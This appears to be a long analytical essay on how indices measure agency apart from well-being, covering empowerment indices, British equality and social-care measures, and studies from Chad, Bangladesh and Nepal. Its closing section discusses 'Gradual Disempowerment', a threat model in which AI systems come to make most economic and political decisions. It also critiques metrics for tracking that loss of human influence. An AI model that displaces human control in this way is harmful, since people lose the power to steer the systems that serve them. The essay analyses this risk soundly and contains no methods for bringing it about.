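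A poverty index also gives everyone in a household the same score. This is reasonable for a dirt floor, which they all share, but not for a say in decisions, which some members may have and others lack. The review suggests interviewing at least the two main decision-makers in each home. Even then, someone has to decide whether a household counts as deprived when the husband has a say and the wife doesn't.

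Adding agency to the index would also change who counts as poor. Suppose a family has an undernourished member and has lost a child within the past five years. Each deprivation has a weight of one-sixth, so together they reach the one-third cutoff and the family counts as poor. If UNDP added agency as a fourth equal dimension, each of these weights would shrink to one-eighth. The family would then score only one-quarter and drop out of the poverty count, unless other deprivations, such as a lack of agency, raised its score to one-third.

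UNDP could lower the threshold to one-quarter to keep that family in, but then a comfortable household would count as poor if its members lacked only agency. A wealthy woman whose husband makes every decision suffers a serious loss, but a food programme that used the index to find hungry families would include her household. A government can avoid both mistakes by asking the agency questions in the same survey and publishing the answers next to the poverty rate, as is sometimes done with indices for individual programmes. It could then also count the poor people who lack a say and the people who lack a say but are not poor.

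## Programme and public-service indices that include agency

People who run a single programme or public service can write their own questions about agency because they aren't limited to figures that nearly every country already collects, but they still have to decide how to use the answers. American aid officials commissioned a separate index of women's empowerment in farming. Britain's equality monitors recorded choice and control alongside outcomes in each area of life, and health economists included control as a weighted part of a well-being score.

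### An index of agency in farming

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) wanted to know whether Feed the Future, the US government's programme against hunger, was giving women more power. *Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (IFPRI, 2012) presented the tool that IFPRI, USAID and OPHI had developed to measure this. Interviewers speak separately to the main woman and the main man in each household so analysts can compare the two.

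USAID chose the five domains to match what it wanted its programme to change. The thresholds in the table come from *The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, 2013).

| Domain | Indicator | Weight | What counts as adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Input in productive decisions | 1/10 | Some input, or feeling able to decide, in at least two types of decision |
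| | Autonomy in production | 1/10 | A Relative Autonomy Index above 1 in at least one of five farming areas |
| Resources | Ownership of assets | 1/15 | Owning at least one major asset, alone or jointly |
| | Purchase, sale or transfer of assets | 1/15 | At least one such right over one farming asset |
| | Credit | 1/15 | A part in at least one decision about a loan |
| Income | Control over use of income | 1/5 | Some say over at least one source of income or type of spending, beyond minor household purchases |
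| Leadership | Group membership | 1/10 | Active in at least one group |
| | Speaking in public | 1/10 | Able to speak up on at least one of three public matters, even "with a great deal of difficulty" |
| Time | Workload | 1/10 | Under 10.5 hours of paid and unpaid work the day before |
| | Leisure | 1/10 | Satisfaction of at least 5 out of 10 |

Most of these thresholds are low. A Guatemalan woman told the researchers that an empowered person could say of her animals, "I can sell them without going to ask permission." The index has a lower standard than hers, since a joint right over one farming asset is enough.

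Analysts score a woman by adding up the weights of the indicators on which she falls short. If the total is more than 20 per cent, she counts as disempowered. This rule gives some odd results. A woman who has no control over income but passes everything else has a total of exactly 20 per cent, so she counts as empowered. Another woman may control her income but have worked eleven hours the previous day, want more leisure and belong to a household that took out no loan in the past year. Her total is 27 per cent, so she counts as disempowered, even if nobody in the household needed a loan.

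The time domain is also closer to well-being than to agency. Long hours may mean that a woman cannot refuse work, but they may also be her choice, as they were for the shelter volunteer who worked late. An analyst who wants to measure agency alone should report the time indicators separately.

#### What the pilots found

The researchers tried the index in late 2011 in parts of Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda, with 350 to 450 households in each country. The samples do not represent the countries as a whole.

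| | Bangladesh | Guatemala | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who counted as empowered | 39.0% | 28.7% | 43.3% |
| Men who counted as empowered | 40.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Average shortfall among disempowered women | 41.6% | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| Women's five-domain score | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.789 |
| Gender parity score | 0.899 | 0.813 | 0.898 |
| **Overall index** | **0.762** | **0.702** | **0.800** |

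The five-domain score combines the share of women who are disempowered with how far they fall short on average. In Bangladesh it is 1 − (0.610 × 0.416) = 0.746. This score makes up nine-tenths of the overall index. The rest is a parity score, which falls when disempowered women do worse than the men they live with.

In the Bangladeshi pilot, women and men were almost equally likely to count as empowered, but they tended to lack different kinds of power. About 25 per cent of women were disempowered and lacked control over income, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of men. The corresponding figures for speaking in public were 28 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men. Even an index devoted to agency can therefore hide a large deficit in one kind of power when another kind offsets it, so someone studying family budgets would need to look at the income indicator separately.

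The headline shares of empowered women also depend on how they are calculated. IFPRI reported in its launch brochure that 31.9 per cent of the Bangladeshi women in the pilot survey were empowered. The later technical paper used the same survey but put the figure seven percentage points higher. In Guatemala, Alkire and colleagues could use data from only 68 per cent of the women because some answers were missing.

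#### Questions that did not make it into the index

Alkire and colleagues tested several questions that they later dropped. One asked whether people like the respondent could generally change things in their community if they wanted to, which was about as close as the survey came to measuring effective power. In Bangladesh, 63 per cent of women passed, compared with 20 per cent of men, while in the other two countries men passed at a higher rate. The team dropped this question because they judged the answers inconsistent.

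Dropping the questions may have been right, since men and women might have understood the wording differently. But it is risky to drop questions because the results are surprising. If designers keep only the indicators that confirm their beliefs about who has power, they can't use the index to find out where those beliefs are wrong.

Another discarded indicator covered help for other people, such as giving money to a family with a sick member or time to build a road. The team left it out because the index was about leadership in groups and activities more directly tied to farming. This choice again leaves out goals that concern other people's lives, although a programme that funds farming has good reason to focus on farming. The same focus means that a woman who runs a successful shop and takes no part in farming decisions may appear disempowered.

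### What happened to autonomy in the shorter survey

Interviewers did not ask the autonomy indicator's questions accurately in any of the three pilots. The Bangladeshi team telephoned people again to get proper answers, but this was impossible in the other two countries. Respondents who did no farming could not give reasons for farming, and Alkire and colleagues counted them as having adequate autonomy if they had no score. This helped raise the share of women with adequate autonomy, which reached 90 per cent in Bangladesh.

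In the pilots, the researchers also asked about six other areas of life, including health, religious faith and family planning. In Guatemala, women who counted as empowered in farming were on average 6 percentage points more likely than other women to feel that they could make decisions in these areas, and the gap in autonomy was almost 30 points. In Uganda, the gaps were 9 points for decision-making and 13 for autonomy. The faulty interviews make these figures uncertain, but the gaps are a reason to improve the autonomy questions before giving up on them.

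The abbreviated index keeps the original's five domains but cuts its ten indicators to six. It drops autonomy in production, along with rights to buy and sell assets, speaking in public, and leisure. ANSIRH, a reproductive-health research group, dates this version to 2014 and describes it as suitable for surveys of whole populations.

The shorter interview is cheaper, but the remaining indicators cover decisions, ownership, group membership and working hours, not a person's reasons for acting. If Rina and Salma, the two hen keepers, give the same answers about decisions and property, they get the same score on the abbreviated index, despite the threat from Rina's husband.

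Organisations that used the index cut some parts and added others. Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues (2019) report in *Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)* that at least 86 organisations in 53 countries had used it by June 2019. They found that some users had shortened the interview by leaving out "key aspects" and that the many local versions had become hard to compare.

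### Three kinds of agency in the project version

Malapit and colleagues designed the project version with thirteen agricultural projects in Africa and South Asia. They sorted its twelve indicators by the kind of agency involved, drawing on a long-standing distinction between power over other people and three forms of power that need not disadvantage anyone.

| Kind of agency | What it means | Indicators |
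|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, or "power within" | A person's self-respect, confidence and awareness of her rights | Autonomy in income; self-efficacy; attitudes to partner violence; respect among household members |
| Instrumental, or "power to" | Her ability to act on her own goals | Input in productive decisions; ownership of assets; access to and decisions on financial services; control over use of income; work balance; visiting important places |
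| Collective, or "power with" | Acting with others for shared interests | Group membership; membership of influential groups |

This version includes autonomy again, but the questions are now about how a woman uses income, not how she farms. The grouping also helps project staff see what kind of change they have produced. For example, if a project runs confidence classes for women whose husbands still make all the decisions, the women's intrinsic agency may rise while their instrumental agency stays the same. A project that gives women land titles might do the reverse.

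The overall score can still hide this. The twelve indicators have equal weight, and a woman counts as empowered if she is adequate on at least nine. She could fail three of the four intrinsic indicators, or both collective ones, and still pass. Projects should therefore publish the results for each kind of agency, as the index allows.

Of the three kinds, the collective indicators come closest to effective power, because an influential group may get an official to act on its members' behalf. But a woman can belong to such a group without having any influence in it. In the original pilots, the researchers also asked about leadership posts and how much input members had, but they left those answers out because so few men or women reached the threshold.

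In the projects that supplied complete data, Malapit and colleagues found that women were more often disempowered than men and fell further short of empowerment. Project staff also wanted to detect harm, such as men's resentment of a project aimed at women or extra work that left women with less time for their own health. An index of agency can detect some of this harm, but it doesn't measure nutrition, which all thirteen projects aimed to improve and planned to assess as a separate outcome.

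This design suits a programme that aims to increase people's agency, because a gain in income or diet cannot substitute for a gain in agency. It is expensive, since interviewers have to find two people in each household and ask them about the whole of the previous day. One day's record is also not very reliable in farming, because the same woman may pass the workload test in the slack season and fail it at harvest. Evaluators who return to a village should therefore do so at the same time of year.

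### Choice and control beside every outcome

A government that monitors inequality has to cover more than a farming project does, because people can lose control over their medical care, education or home as well as their work. *'Operationalizing' the capability approach as a basis for equality and human rights* (Burchardt and Vizard, 2011) describes the framework that resulted from Britain's work on this in the 2000s.

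The Equalities Review, an independent investigation that the Prime Minister had set up, adopted the capability approach as its measurement framework in February 2007 and recommended that all public bodies use it. A new commission was due to take over the monitoring of equality and human rights later that year. According to Burchardt and Vizard, its work would cover gender, ethnicity, disability, age, sexual orientation, transgender status, and religion or belief.

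The resulting Equality Measurement Framework divides life into ten domains. Analysts look for three kinds of inequality in each. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Aspect | What analysts compare | Example from a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionings | What people achieve | Did the patient recover? |
| Treatment | How other people and institutions deal with them | Did staff treat her with respect? |
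| Autonomy | How much choice and control they have | Did she have a real say in whether to have the operation? |

Suppose 90 per cent of disabled patients and 90 per cent of other patients recover after an operation, and 95 per cent of each group say that staff were respectful. Only 50 per cent of the disabled patients had a real say in the decision, compared with 80 per cent of the others. A report on recovery or courtesy would show no inequality. Analysts who follow the framework would find a gap of 30 percentage points in autonomy, which a better recovery rate could not reduce.

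How people are treated is a useful addition to Sen's pair of agency and well-being. A patient may get the operation she chose from a surgeon who humiliates her, and this wrongs her even if her health and control are intact. A survey without a separate category for such complaints might record them as a loss of control, or might not record them at all.

The autonomy questions were the hardest part, because existing surveys did not supply ready-made measures. Burchardt, Evans and Holder (2010), in *Measuring Inequality*, took on the problem, defining autonomy as "the degree of empowerment in decisions about one's own life". Their review of earlier ideas covers self-reflection, direct and indirect control, and what they call the opportunity structure. These correspond to three ways in which a patient might lack a say:

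- **Self-reflection.** She has never considered refusing an operation, because she takes it for granted that patients do as doctors tell them.
- **Direct and indirect control.** She wants to refuse, but neither she nor anyone acting for her can make the doctors listen.
- **Opportunity structure.** The doctors would respect her choice, but the hospital offers only one treatment.

A question such as "Did you have a say?" could miss the first patient, who never wanted a say, and the last, who had one but nothing to choose between. Burchardt and colleagues also include indirect control, which avoids treating everyone who relies on a helper as powerless. This matters a great deal for disabled people.

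The framework's main drawback is its size. Ten domains with three aspects each make thirty kinds of result. Comparing people by each of the seven characteristics raises this to 210 sets of comparisons, even with only one indicator for each kind of result. That is too many for a headline, and the framework has no weights for deciding whether a country has improved overall when health becomes more equal and control becomes less equal. This drawback is acceptable for a monitoring body, whose job is to find injustices, not to rank countries.

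The focus on inequality is a more serious weakness. If the hospital stopped asking patients for their views, the share with a say would fall to zero in both groups, and the 30-point gap would disappear. Analysts who reported only the gap would record this as progress, so they also need to publish the level of control in each group.

### Control as one item in a well-being score

Some decisions require a single total. For example, a council with a fixed budget may have to choose between a meals service and a scheme that lets disabled people hire their own assistants, and it needs a common unit to compare what each buys for the money. British researchers developed two measures for such comparisons, and both include a form of control.

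ICECAP-A, a capability measure for adults, has five questions with four possible answers each. Flynn and colleagues estimated its British weights in *Scoring the ICECAP-A Capability Instrument* (2015). They showed members of the public descriptions of lives and asked them to pick the best and worst feature of each. A score of 1 means full capability on all five attributes, and 0 means no capability on any of them. The weights below are rounded.

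| Attribute | Full | Second level | Third level | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling settled and secure | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Love, friendship and support | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Being independent | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Achievement and progress | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment and pleasure | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A hypothetical widow lives alone and is completely independent, but she has only a little love and support and feels secure in only a few areas of her life. She moves in with her sister, who takes over everything, and loses all her independence, which lowers her score by 0.18. She now has a lot of love and support, which adds 0.13, and feels secure in many areas, which adds 0.09. Her score rises by 0.04, so an evaluator who saw only the total would report that she had gained capability.

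She may well be happier, and she may have chosen the move, but her score would be the same if her sister had forced her into it. The word "independent" also suggests direct control. Someone whose assistant carries out her every instruction might truthfully answer that she is not at all independent, although she has a great deal of effective power.

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) covers eight areas of life. One is control over daily life, which includes having things done for you as you like and when you want. Netten and colleagues estimated the weights in *Outcomes of social care for adults* (2012). A person's score is 0.203 times the sum of her eight weights, one for each area, minus 0.466. On this scale, 1 is the best possible state and 0 is as bad as being dead.

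The public gave control more weight than any other area. Going from as much control as one wants to none at all lowers the score by 0.203. No improvement in a single other area can offset that, but improvements in two areas can. For example, a man living at home might have adequate control over his day but not always get proper meals and not be clean enough. If he moves to a care home where staff feed and wash him adequately but make every decision for him, the gains in food and cleanliness can offset his loss of control.

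| Area | At home | Weight | In the care home | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over daily life | Adequate | 0.919 | None | 0.000 |
| Food and drink | Not always adequate or timely | 0.294 | Adequate | 0.775 |
| Personal cleanliness | Less than adequate | 0.265 | Adequate | 0.789 |
| **Total for the three areas** | | **1.478** | | **1.564** |

If the other five areas stay the same, his overall score rises by just under 0.02. The care home appears slightly better than his own home, although he no longer decides when to get up. The weights reflect the average preferences of people who were not in his position, and he might reject the exchange.

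The main problem is therefore that adding control to food and washing lets improvements in those make up for a loss of control, whatever weight control is given. Economists who compare the costs of services have to accept some trade-off of this kind, and a public survey is a reasonable way to set it. The same total would be a poor way to inspect the care home, because an inspector needs to know that residents have lost control even when their meals are excellent.

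ASCOT's question has another weakness as a measure of agency. Its top answer is that a person has as much control as he wants, so a resident who no longer wants any control could choose it. An inspector could check for this by asking the resident when he last wanted to get up at a different time and what the staff did about it.

Councils can keep the total for budget decisions and also report the share of residents with no control. They already collect the answer about control to calculate the score, so this would require no extra interviews. It is much cheaper than the farming index or the Equality Measurement Framework, but a council can't learn from one question about daily life which decisions residents have lost or who now makes them.

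## Checking that agency measures carry separate information

If the people with the most control were always the best off, a council that already measures how well its residents live would not need to pay for questions about control as well. Researchers check whether the two measures overlap in this way by asking the same people both sets of questions and calculating the correlation between the scores, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation near 1 means that people who score high on one measure nearly always score high on the other, while a correlation near 0 means that one score is little help in guessing the other.

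### Autonomy and satisfaction with life

*Measuring Women’s Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index* (Vaz, Pratley and Alkire, 2016) made this comparison for the RAI. It used a 2012 national survey of 3,365 men and 6,232 women in 4,426 households. The survey covered eight areas, including paid work, household chores and group membership. Unlike in the Bangladesh survey, interviewers also asked people why they did *not* do something. A woman without a job could say whether she stayed at home by choice or because someone would be angry if she went out to work.

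The same people answered questions about their happiness, life satisfaction and sense of purpose. The highest correlation between any of these answers and an RAI score was 0.25, so the two shared about 6 per cent of their variation. Women with higher autonomy in most areas were a little more satisfied with their "free choice and control", but that correlation never exceeded 0.10.

Some of the links were negative. Women who did their chores or joined groups for their own reasons tended to be less satisfied with life than women who did so under pressure. Men whose reasons for not working were their own also tended to be less satisfied than other men who weren't working. Vaz and colleagues suggest that men who have been out of work for a long time may get used to it and come to describe it as their choice, while still feeling that they have failed their families. If so, their high scores are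 a doubtful sign of freedom, but their satisfaction with life would be an even worse one.

A bad questionnaire would also produce weak correlations, because random answers don't correlate with anything. In most areas, answers meant to capture the same motive agreed reasonably well. They did not for major household purchases, so those results deserve little weight. As a rough estimate for the other areas, if noise made up 40 per cent of the variation in each measure, a recorded correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true one of about 0.42. Well-being would still explain less than a fifth of the variation in autonomy.

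The RAI had no significant correlation with where people placed themselves on a ladder of power, in any area or for either sex. Some difference is reasonable, because the ladder measures how much power people have and the RAI measures why they act. But both are supposed to measure agency, so the lack of correlation suggests that at least one of them does it poorly. Vaz and colleagues suspect the ladder, because optimists may place themselves higher than pessimists with the same power.

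The researchers also used the Chad data to simplify the index. People's answers did not separate fear of punishment from the wish to please, so the researchers merged these into one "controlled" motive with a weight of −3, against +3 for the autonomous one. For the two hen keepers, the change would move Rina from −1 to 0 and Salma from 5 to 4.5. The new scores correlated with the old at 0.95 or higher, so future surveys could ask fewer questions, at least in Chad.

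### Schooling and income as stand-ins

Agency might differ from happiness and still be predictable from facts that every survey records. Vaz and colleagues tested this in rural Bangladesh, with data from 5,500 households collected between December 2011 and March 2012. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations with the RAI across the thirteen areas of life.

| RAI compared with | Men | Women |
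|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Household spending per head | 0.08 to 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Making the decision, or feeling able to | −0.04 to 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Satisfaction with own decisions in that area | 0.26 to 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The researchers then combined age, schooling, spending, housing, possessions, occupation and region in a single calculation. In the four areas with published results, these factors together accounted for only 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in women's autonomy and 17 to 26 per cent in men's. Region mattered a good deal. Women's schooling was clearly linked to their autonomy only in protecting themselves from violence.

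A proxy that works in one country may also fail in another. In Chad, older women had more autonomy in chores and paid work, even after the researchers allowed for other differences, but age made no difference in Bangladesh. Men's autonomy rose with schooling in Chad and with household spending in Bangladesh. For women, neither schooling nor income was a reasonable proxy for autonomy in either country. This counts against using literacy and income to represent agency, as several World Bank country studies did.

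It also shows that the RAI differs from material well-being, since household spending is a standard measure of that. But the Bangladesh analysis did not include health or life satisfaction, so the evidence on those comes only from Chad. The third row of the table shows that whether a woman makes a decision, or feels that she could, is almost unrelated to why she acts as she does. A survey that includes only one of these questions will miss most of what the other would have shown.

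### What women in Nepal understood by the questions

A score can differ from every measure of well-being and still have little to do with agency, if people misunderstand the questions. Gram, Morrison and colleagues (2016), in *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women’s Empowerment*, checked for this in two districts on the plains of southern Nepal. They started from the Chad questionnaire and asked seven women to explain how they arrived at each answer.

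Much of it did not work. The women struggled to choose between "agree" and "disagree", let alone between degrees of each. One said she *strongly disagreed* that she stayed at home to avoid trouble, but explained that her parents would scold her if she went out to work, which is a reason to agree. None of the women knew the formal word for "valuable". For "enjoy", the translators could use a word that suggests fun or a milder one for something good. Women readily accepted the milder word but rejected the other with some indignation, because they worked out of poverty and often in pain. The translator's choice of word could therefore decide whether a woman appeared to act from her own motives.

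The statement "because I get a benefit" was supposed to indicate outside pressure, but the women took it to mean feeding their families or recovering from an illness. In Chad, too, people's answers about rewards often correlated with their answers about their own values. These findings support the suspicion that a low RAI for paid work may reflect only a need for money.

The researchers replaced the scale with yes-or-no answers, dropped the confusing statements and changed "other people" to "your family members". The final version has four statements about outside pressure, four about a woman's own reasons and one that is not scored. Her score is the number of her own reasons minus the number of pressures, so it runs from −4 to 4. Two more women tried this version and found it much easier.

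#### Pressure and willingness rose together

The statistical tests used answers from 511 women on the original version and 509 on the revised one. As in Chad, the answers fell into two groups, one for outside pressure and one for a woman's own reasons. In Nepal the two were positively correlated, at 0.64, although according to the theory behind the RAI, women who report more of one should report less of the other. Highly educated, wealthy women with a say in household decisions reported less pressure, as expected, but they also reported fewer reasons of their own.

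Gram and colleagues offer three explanations. Some women may be more strongly motivated, especially if they think of their work as necessary for survival. Women under pressure at home may feel obliged to tell an interviewer that they like what they do. Or they may have come to accept the demands on them as right, in which case a high score for acting for their own reasons "may reflect internalized oppression rather than agency freedom". The survey could not show which explanation was correct.

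Whatever the cause, this is another reason to publish the separate answers beside the total. A dutiful daughter-in-law under constant orders may say yes to all eight statements and score 0. A woman who says no to all eight, because she hardly cares about the activity and nobody is pushing her to do it, gets the same score.

Differences between interviewers also accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in reported pressure and 48 per cent in women's own reasons. Each interviewer worked in different villages, so some of this variation may have reflected real differences between the villages. When 11 interviewers later took turns questioning the same 12 women with the revised version, the figures fell to 11 per cent and zero, though the sample was tiny. Women scored about a third of a standard deviation lower when other household members were present.

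Better wording would not remove every ambiguity. In an endnote, Gram, Morrison and their co-authors imagine a wife whose husband does not want her to take a job. After careful thought, she decides she would rather make him happy and leaves the choice to him. She is acting on his wishes if an analyst counts only the decision about the job, but on her own if the analyst also counts her decision to defer to him. The RAI does not settle which reading is right. An interviewer could at least ask whether she could take the decision back, which would show whether she still has some effective power or has given it up.

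### A trial of food, cash and women's groups

Surveys like these compare different people at one moment. A stronger test is to change people's circumstances and see whether agency and well-being change together. A trial in the same two districts of Nepal comes close to this. Saville, Shrestha and colleagues (2018), in *Impact on birth weight and child growth of Participatory Learning and Action*, randomly divided 80 rural areas into four sets of 20. One set kept the existing government services. The other three got women's groups, which met monthly to discuss nutrition in pregnancy and plan ways to improve it. In one of these three sets, pregnant women also received 750 rupees (about $7.50) a month, and in another they received 10 kilograms of fortified flour.

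Gram, Morrison and colleagues (2018) published the effects on agency separately, in *Do Participatory Learning and Action Women’s Groups Alone or Combined with Cash*. They used the revised questionnaire with 1,309 pregnant women. The figures below are differences from the areas with only government services. Differences that chance is unlikely to explain are in bold.

| | Groups alone | Groups and cash | Groups and food |
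|---|---|---|---|
| Birthweight (grams) | +29 | +51 | **+78** |
| Agency in household chores | +0.09 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Agency in seeking health care | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Agency in work outside the home | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Agency in taking part in groups | **+0.53** | **+1.33** | **+1.14** |

Birthweight and agency did not change together. The babies in the food areas were heavier, but their mothers had no more agency at home or in getting health care. Agency in taking part in groups rose everywhere, and most with cash. It rose even in areas where the researchers could not detect a change in birthweight.

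The birthweight result is uncertain. Because of unrest, the team weighed only 2,087 babies within three days of birth, a response rate of 22 per cent. The plausible range for the food areas is 14 to 142 grams and overlaps heavily with the range for cash, so the trial does not show that food worked better than cash. At an average age of nine months, the children's weight for their age was no different from that of other children.

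The effect of age makes it less likely that women's agency at home seemed unchanged only because the questionnaire was too blunt to detect a change. Women of 35 or over scored 1.44 points higher on work outside the home than women under 20, and 1.18 points higher on household chores, as anthropologists who have studied the region would expect. Answers about who decides on large purchases, food and the woman's own pregnancy, and about where she stands on a ladder of power, did not change detectably either. *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* treats this agreement as a sign that the finding does not depend on the choice of measure.

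One possible reason is that none of the meetings was devoted to women's power, and mothers-in-law often brought their daughters-in-law and watched them throughout, which made it nearly impossible to discuss who ruled the household.

#### How real was the gain in groups?

The questionnaire may explain part of the one clear gain in agency. Interviewers asked women who attended groups why they went, and women who did not attend why they stayed away. In the areas with only government services, 12 per cent of women attended any group, compared with 43 per cent where there were groups alone, 91 per cent where there were groups with food and 97 per cent where there were groups with cash. The trial therefore moved many women from the questions about staying away to the questions about attending. In Chad, people scored much higher on questions about things they did than on those about things they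 did not do, and Vaz and colleagues warned that the two might not be comparable.

Dividing each gain by the increase in attendance gives between 1.4 and 1.7 points per additional attender in all three sets of areas. This could happen if switching questions raised the score by a fixed amount, or if women who rarely left the house enjoyed going out. Gram and colleagues favour the second explanation, pointing out that at least 91 per cent of those who attended groups in the trial areas said they went because they wanted to. The interviewers could have tested which explanation was right by asking every woman whether she could go to a group if she wished, and whether she could stay away.

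#### The mothers' own meals

Birthweight has a more basic limitation for this purpose because it measures the baby's health, not the mother's. A healthy baby may be one of the mother's goals, which in Sen's terms would make it closer to her agency achievement than to her own well-being. Her own diet is a better comparison. In *Relative power*, Harris-Fry, Saville and colleagues (2022) studied the diets of women in the trial who lived in joint households with their mothers-in-law.

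Pregnant women in the cash areas got shares of several foods that were two to three percentage points larger than in the comparison group, and they scored 0.67 points higher on a ten-point measure of their power in the household. In the food areas, the women's share of staples rose by two points, but the effect on their power was weaker, and there was no sign that power explained the larger share. The researchers think families let the women have the flour because nobody else much liked it and people called it medicine for pregnant women. A woman's diet can therefore improve without her gaining any say over how the family divides its food.

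The gain in power with cash conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that the ladder of power did not change. In the larger sample, which included couples living on their own, women in the cash areas averaged 5.27 on the ladder, compared with 4.72 for women with only government services. This gap is similar to that gain, but after adjusting for other differences between the women, the researchers could not rule out chance. Cash may well have given some women slightly more power. If it did, well-being and agency improved together in the cash areas, whereas there was much less sign of this in the food areas.

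### A single question about control

The World Values Survey, which interviews national samples in dozens of countries every few years, includes a simpler question than those in the RAI questionnaire. It asks people how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out, on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). People who report more control generally also report more satisfaction with their lives.

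UNDP used answers of this kind in its 2023/24 Human Development Report, which said that about half of people worldwide felt they had little or no control over their lives, and more than two-thirds felt they had little influence on their government's decisions. The gap between the two figures is a good reason to ask about private life and public decisions separately. Someone who chooses her own job and husband may still feel she has no influence on the government.

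Like the ladder of power, the question about control covers every part of life at once. It also combines freedom of choice and control in one answer. For example, a tenant may be free to choose among three flats but have no control over how much the rent on any of them will rise.

The Chad survey included a similarly named item, but it asked how *satisfied* people were with their free choice and control. Someone who has little control and expects no more could answer high on that item and low on the World Values Survey question. So the weak link between the RAI and satisfaction with control in Chad does not show how the RAI would compare with the World Values Survey question.

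### Explaining a high correlation

Suppose a council surveys people who receive care at home and finds a correlation of 0.6 between their control over their day and their satisfaction with life. Whether the council can safely drop the question about control to save money depends on why the two answers are correlated.

Control may make people more satisfied. A man who can choose when his carer arrives, for example, may sleep better and see his friends. But healthy, cheerful people may also be more likely to insist on what they want, and so get more control. The council could test this by letting people in randomly selected districts choose their visiting times, and interviewing everyone in all districts before and after the change. If satisfaction rose only where people gained the choice, control would be the likely cause.

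Even a randomised trial can leave it unclear how a treatment had its effect. Harris-Fry and colleagues estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the women's greater power explains about 14 per cent of the effect of cash on their share of food. The trial randomised the cash but not the women's power, so something else could have affected both their power and their share of food. The staff who handed out the money also told families that it belonged to the pregnant women, and a family might have given a woman more food for that reason alone.

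A second possibility is that both answers reflect the respondent's mood. Someone interviewed on a bad day may give low marks to everything. Asking the two questions in different weeks would reduce the effect of a passing mood, but not of a lasting temperament. To account for temperament, the council needs evidence that does not depend on how the person feels, such as a record of the visiting times people requested and when carers came. If people whose requests were met were also more satisfied, mood could not be the whole explanation. A relative's account would also help, but the council could not treat it as fact, because husbands and wives in the African surveys often disagreed about who made the decisions.

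The two measures may also overlap in content. In Bangladesh, the RAI correlated most highly with people's satisfaction with their own decisions in the same area of life, which partly measures the same thing: whether they act as they want to. UNDP's two 1995 gender indices both included income as one of three equal parts. If all the parts varied equally and were otherwise unrelated, the shared income figure alone would produce a correlation of one-third between the indices. An analyst can test for this by removing the shared parts and recalculating the correlation.

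If the link survives all these checks, control and satisfaction go together under the council's present arrangements. The council could then ask about control less often, or ask only a sample of residents. It should not stop asking, because a new contractor might keep people satisfied while fixing every visiting time centrally, and the council could then no longer infer control from satisfaction.

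## What current measures of human influence over AI capture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the spread of AI could leave whole societies well served but without a say, as the new contractor might leave the council's residents. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because nobody has yet been able to run an economy or a state without human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages needs those citizens to be productive and reasonably cooperative. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have much less reason to listen to them.

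In Sen's terms, people can lose agency without losing well-being. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions while people keep their wealth, perhaps through shares or a universal basic income. The economy booms, and quality of life may not fall at all.

Their definition of alignment doesn't quite fit this worry, because they call a system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. By that definition, the heating company that takes no requests is aligned with tenants who like warm mornings. However, they define disempowered people in terms of power, as those unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". A measure of alignment in their sense could therefore stay high while people became disempowered.

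### The metrics in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each of the three systems. On one reasonable count there are thirteen:

- **Economy:** labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make; the amount AI systems spend without supervision; and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
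- **Culture:** the share of widely consumed content that people created; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture passes from person to person; the ability of AI systems to sway people's emotions, write persuasively or create ideologies; and the influence of deployed systems on their users.
- **Politics:** the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and security; and how effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

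Six of these measures record who or what does the work or makes the decision. They are the two shares of GDP, corporate decisions, unsupervised spending, human-made content, and AI's role in law and security. All six measure direct control. They measure achievement rather than freedom because they show what happened but don't show what people could have changed. Suppose one company's board lets an AI system choose suppliers but can overrule it at any time, while another board no longer understands the choices well enough to object. Both companies would have the same fraction of decisions made by AI.

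These six measures could still be useful as early warnings. A strike can win dockworkers concessions only while the port needs their labour. Labour's share of GDP in the United States has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so a long fall would suggest that workers were losing this kind of leverage. Such a fall would not show that people had lost power overall, since voters might keep firm control of a state that no longer needed their labour.

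Metrics of direct control can also make a remedy look like harm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that would argue for people's interests "with high fidelity". If every citizen had one during negotiations over a new law, people might have more effective power, but the metric for AI's role in policy-making would show only that AI was doing more. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement.

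The wealth metric doesn't belong with the others because wealth is a means to well-being and also gives buyers some power over what companies produce, so a change in the metric could reflect a change in either well-being or power. Income caused the same problem in UNDP's two gender indices of 1995. The metric also compares industries rather than people. If pension funds covering the whole population owned the AI-heavy industries, wealth could move towards those industries without making anyone poorer.

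Wealth and influence may move in opposite directions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which hands out AI-generated wealth gains economic leverage over its citizens. A generous payment could protect people's living standards while making them more dependent on it.

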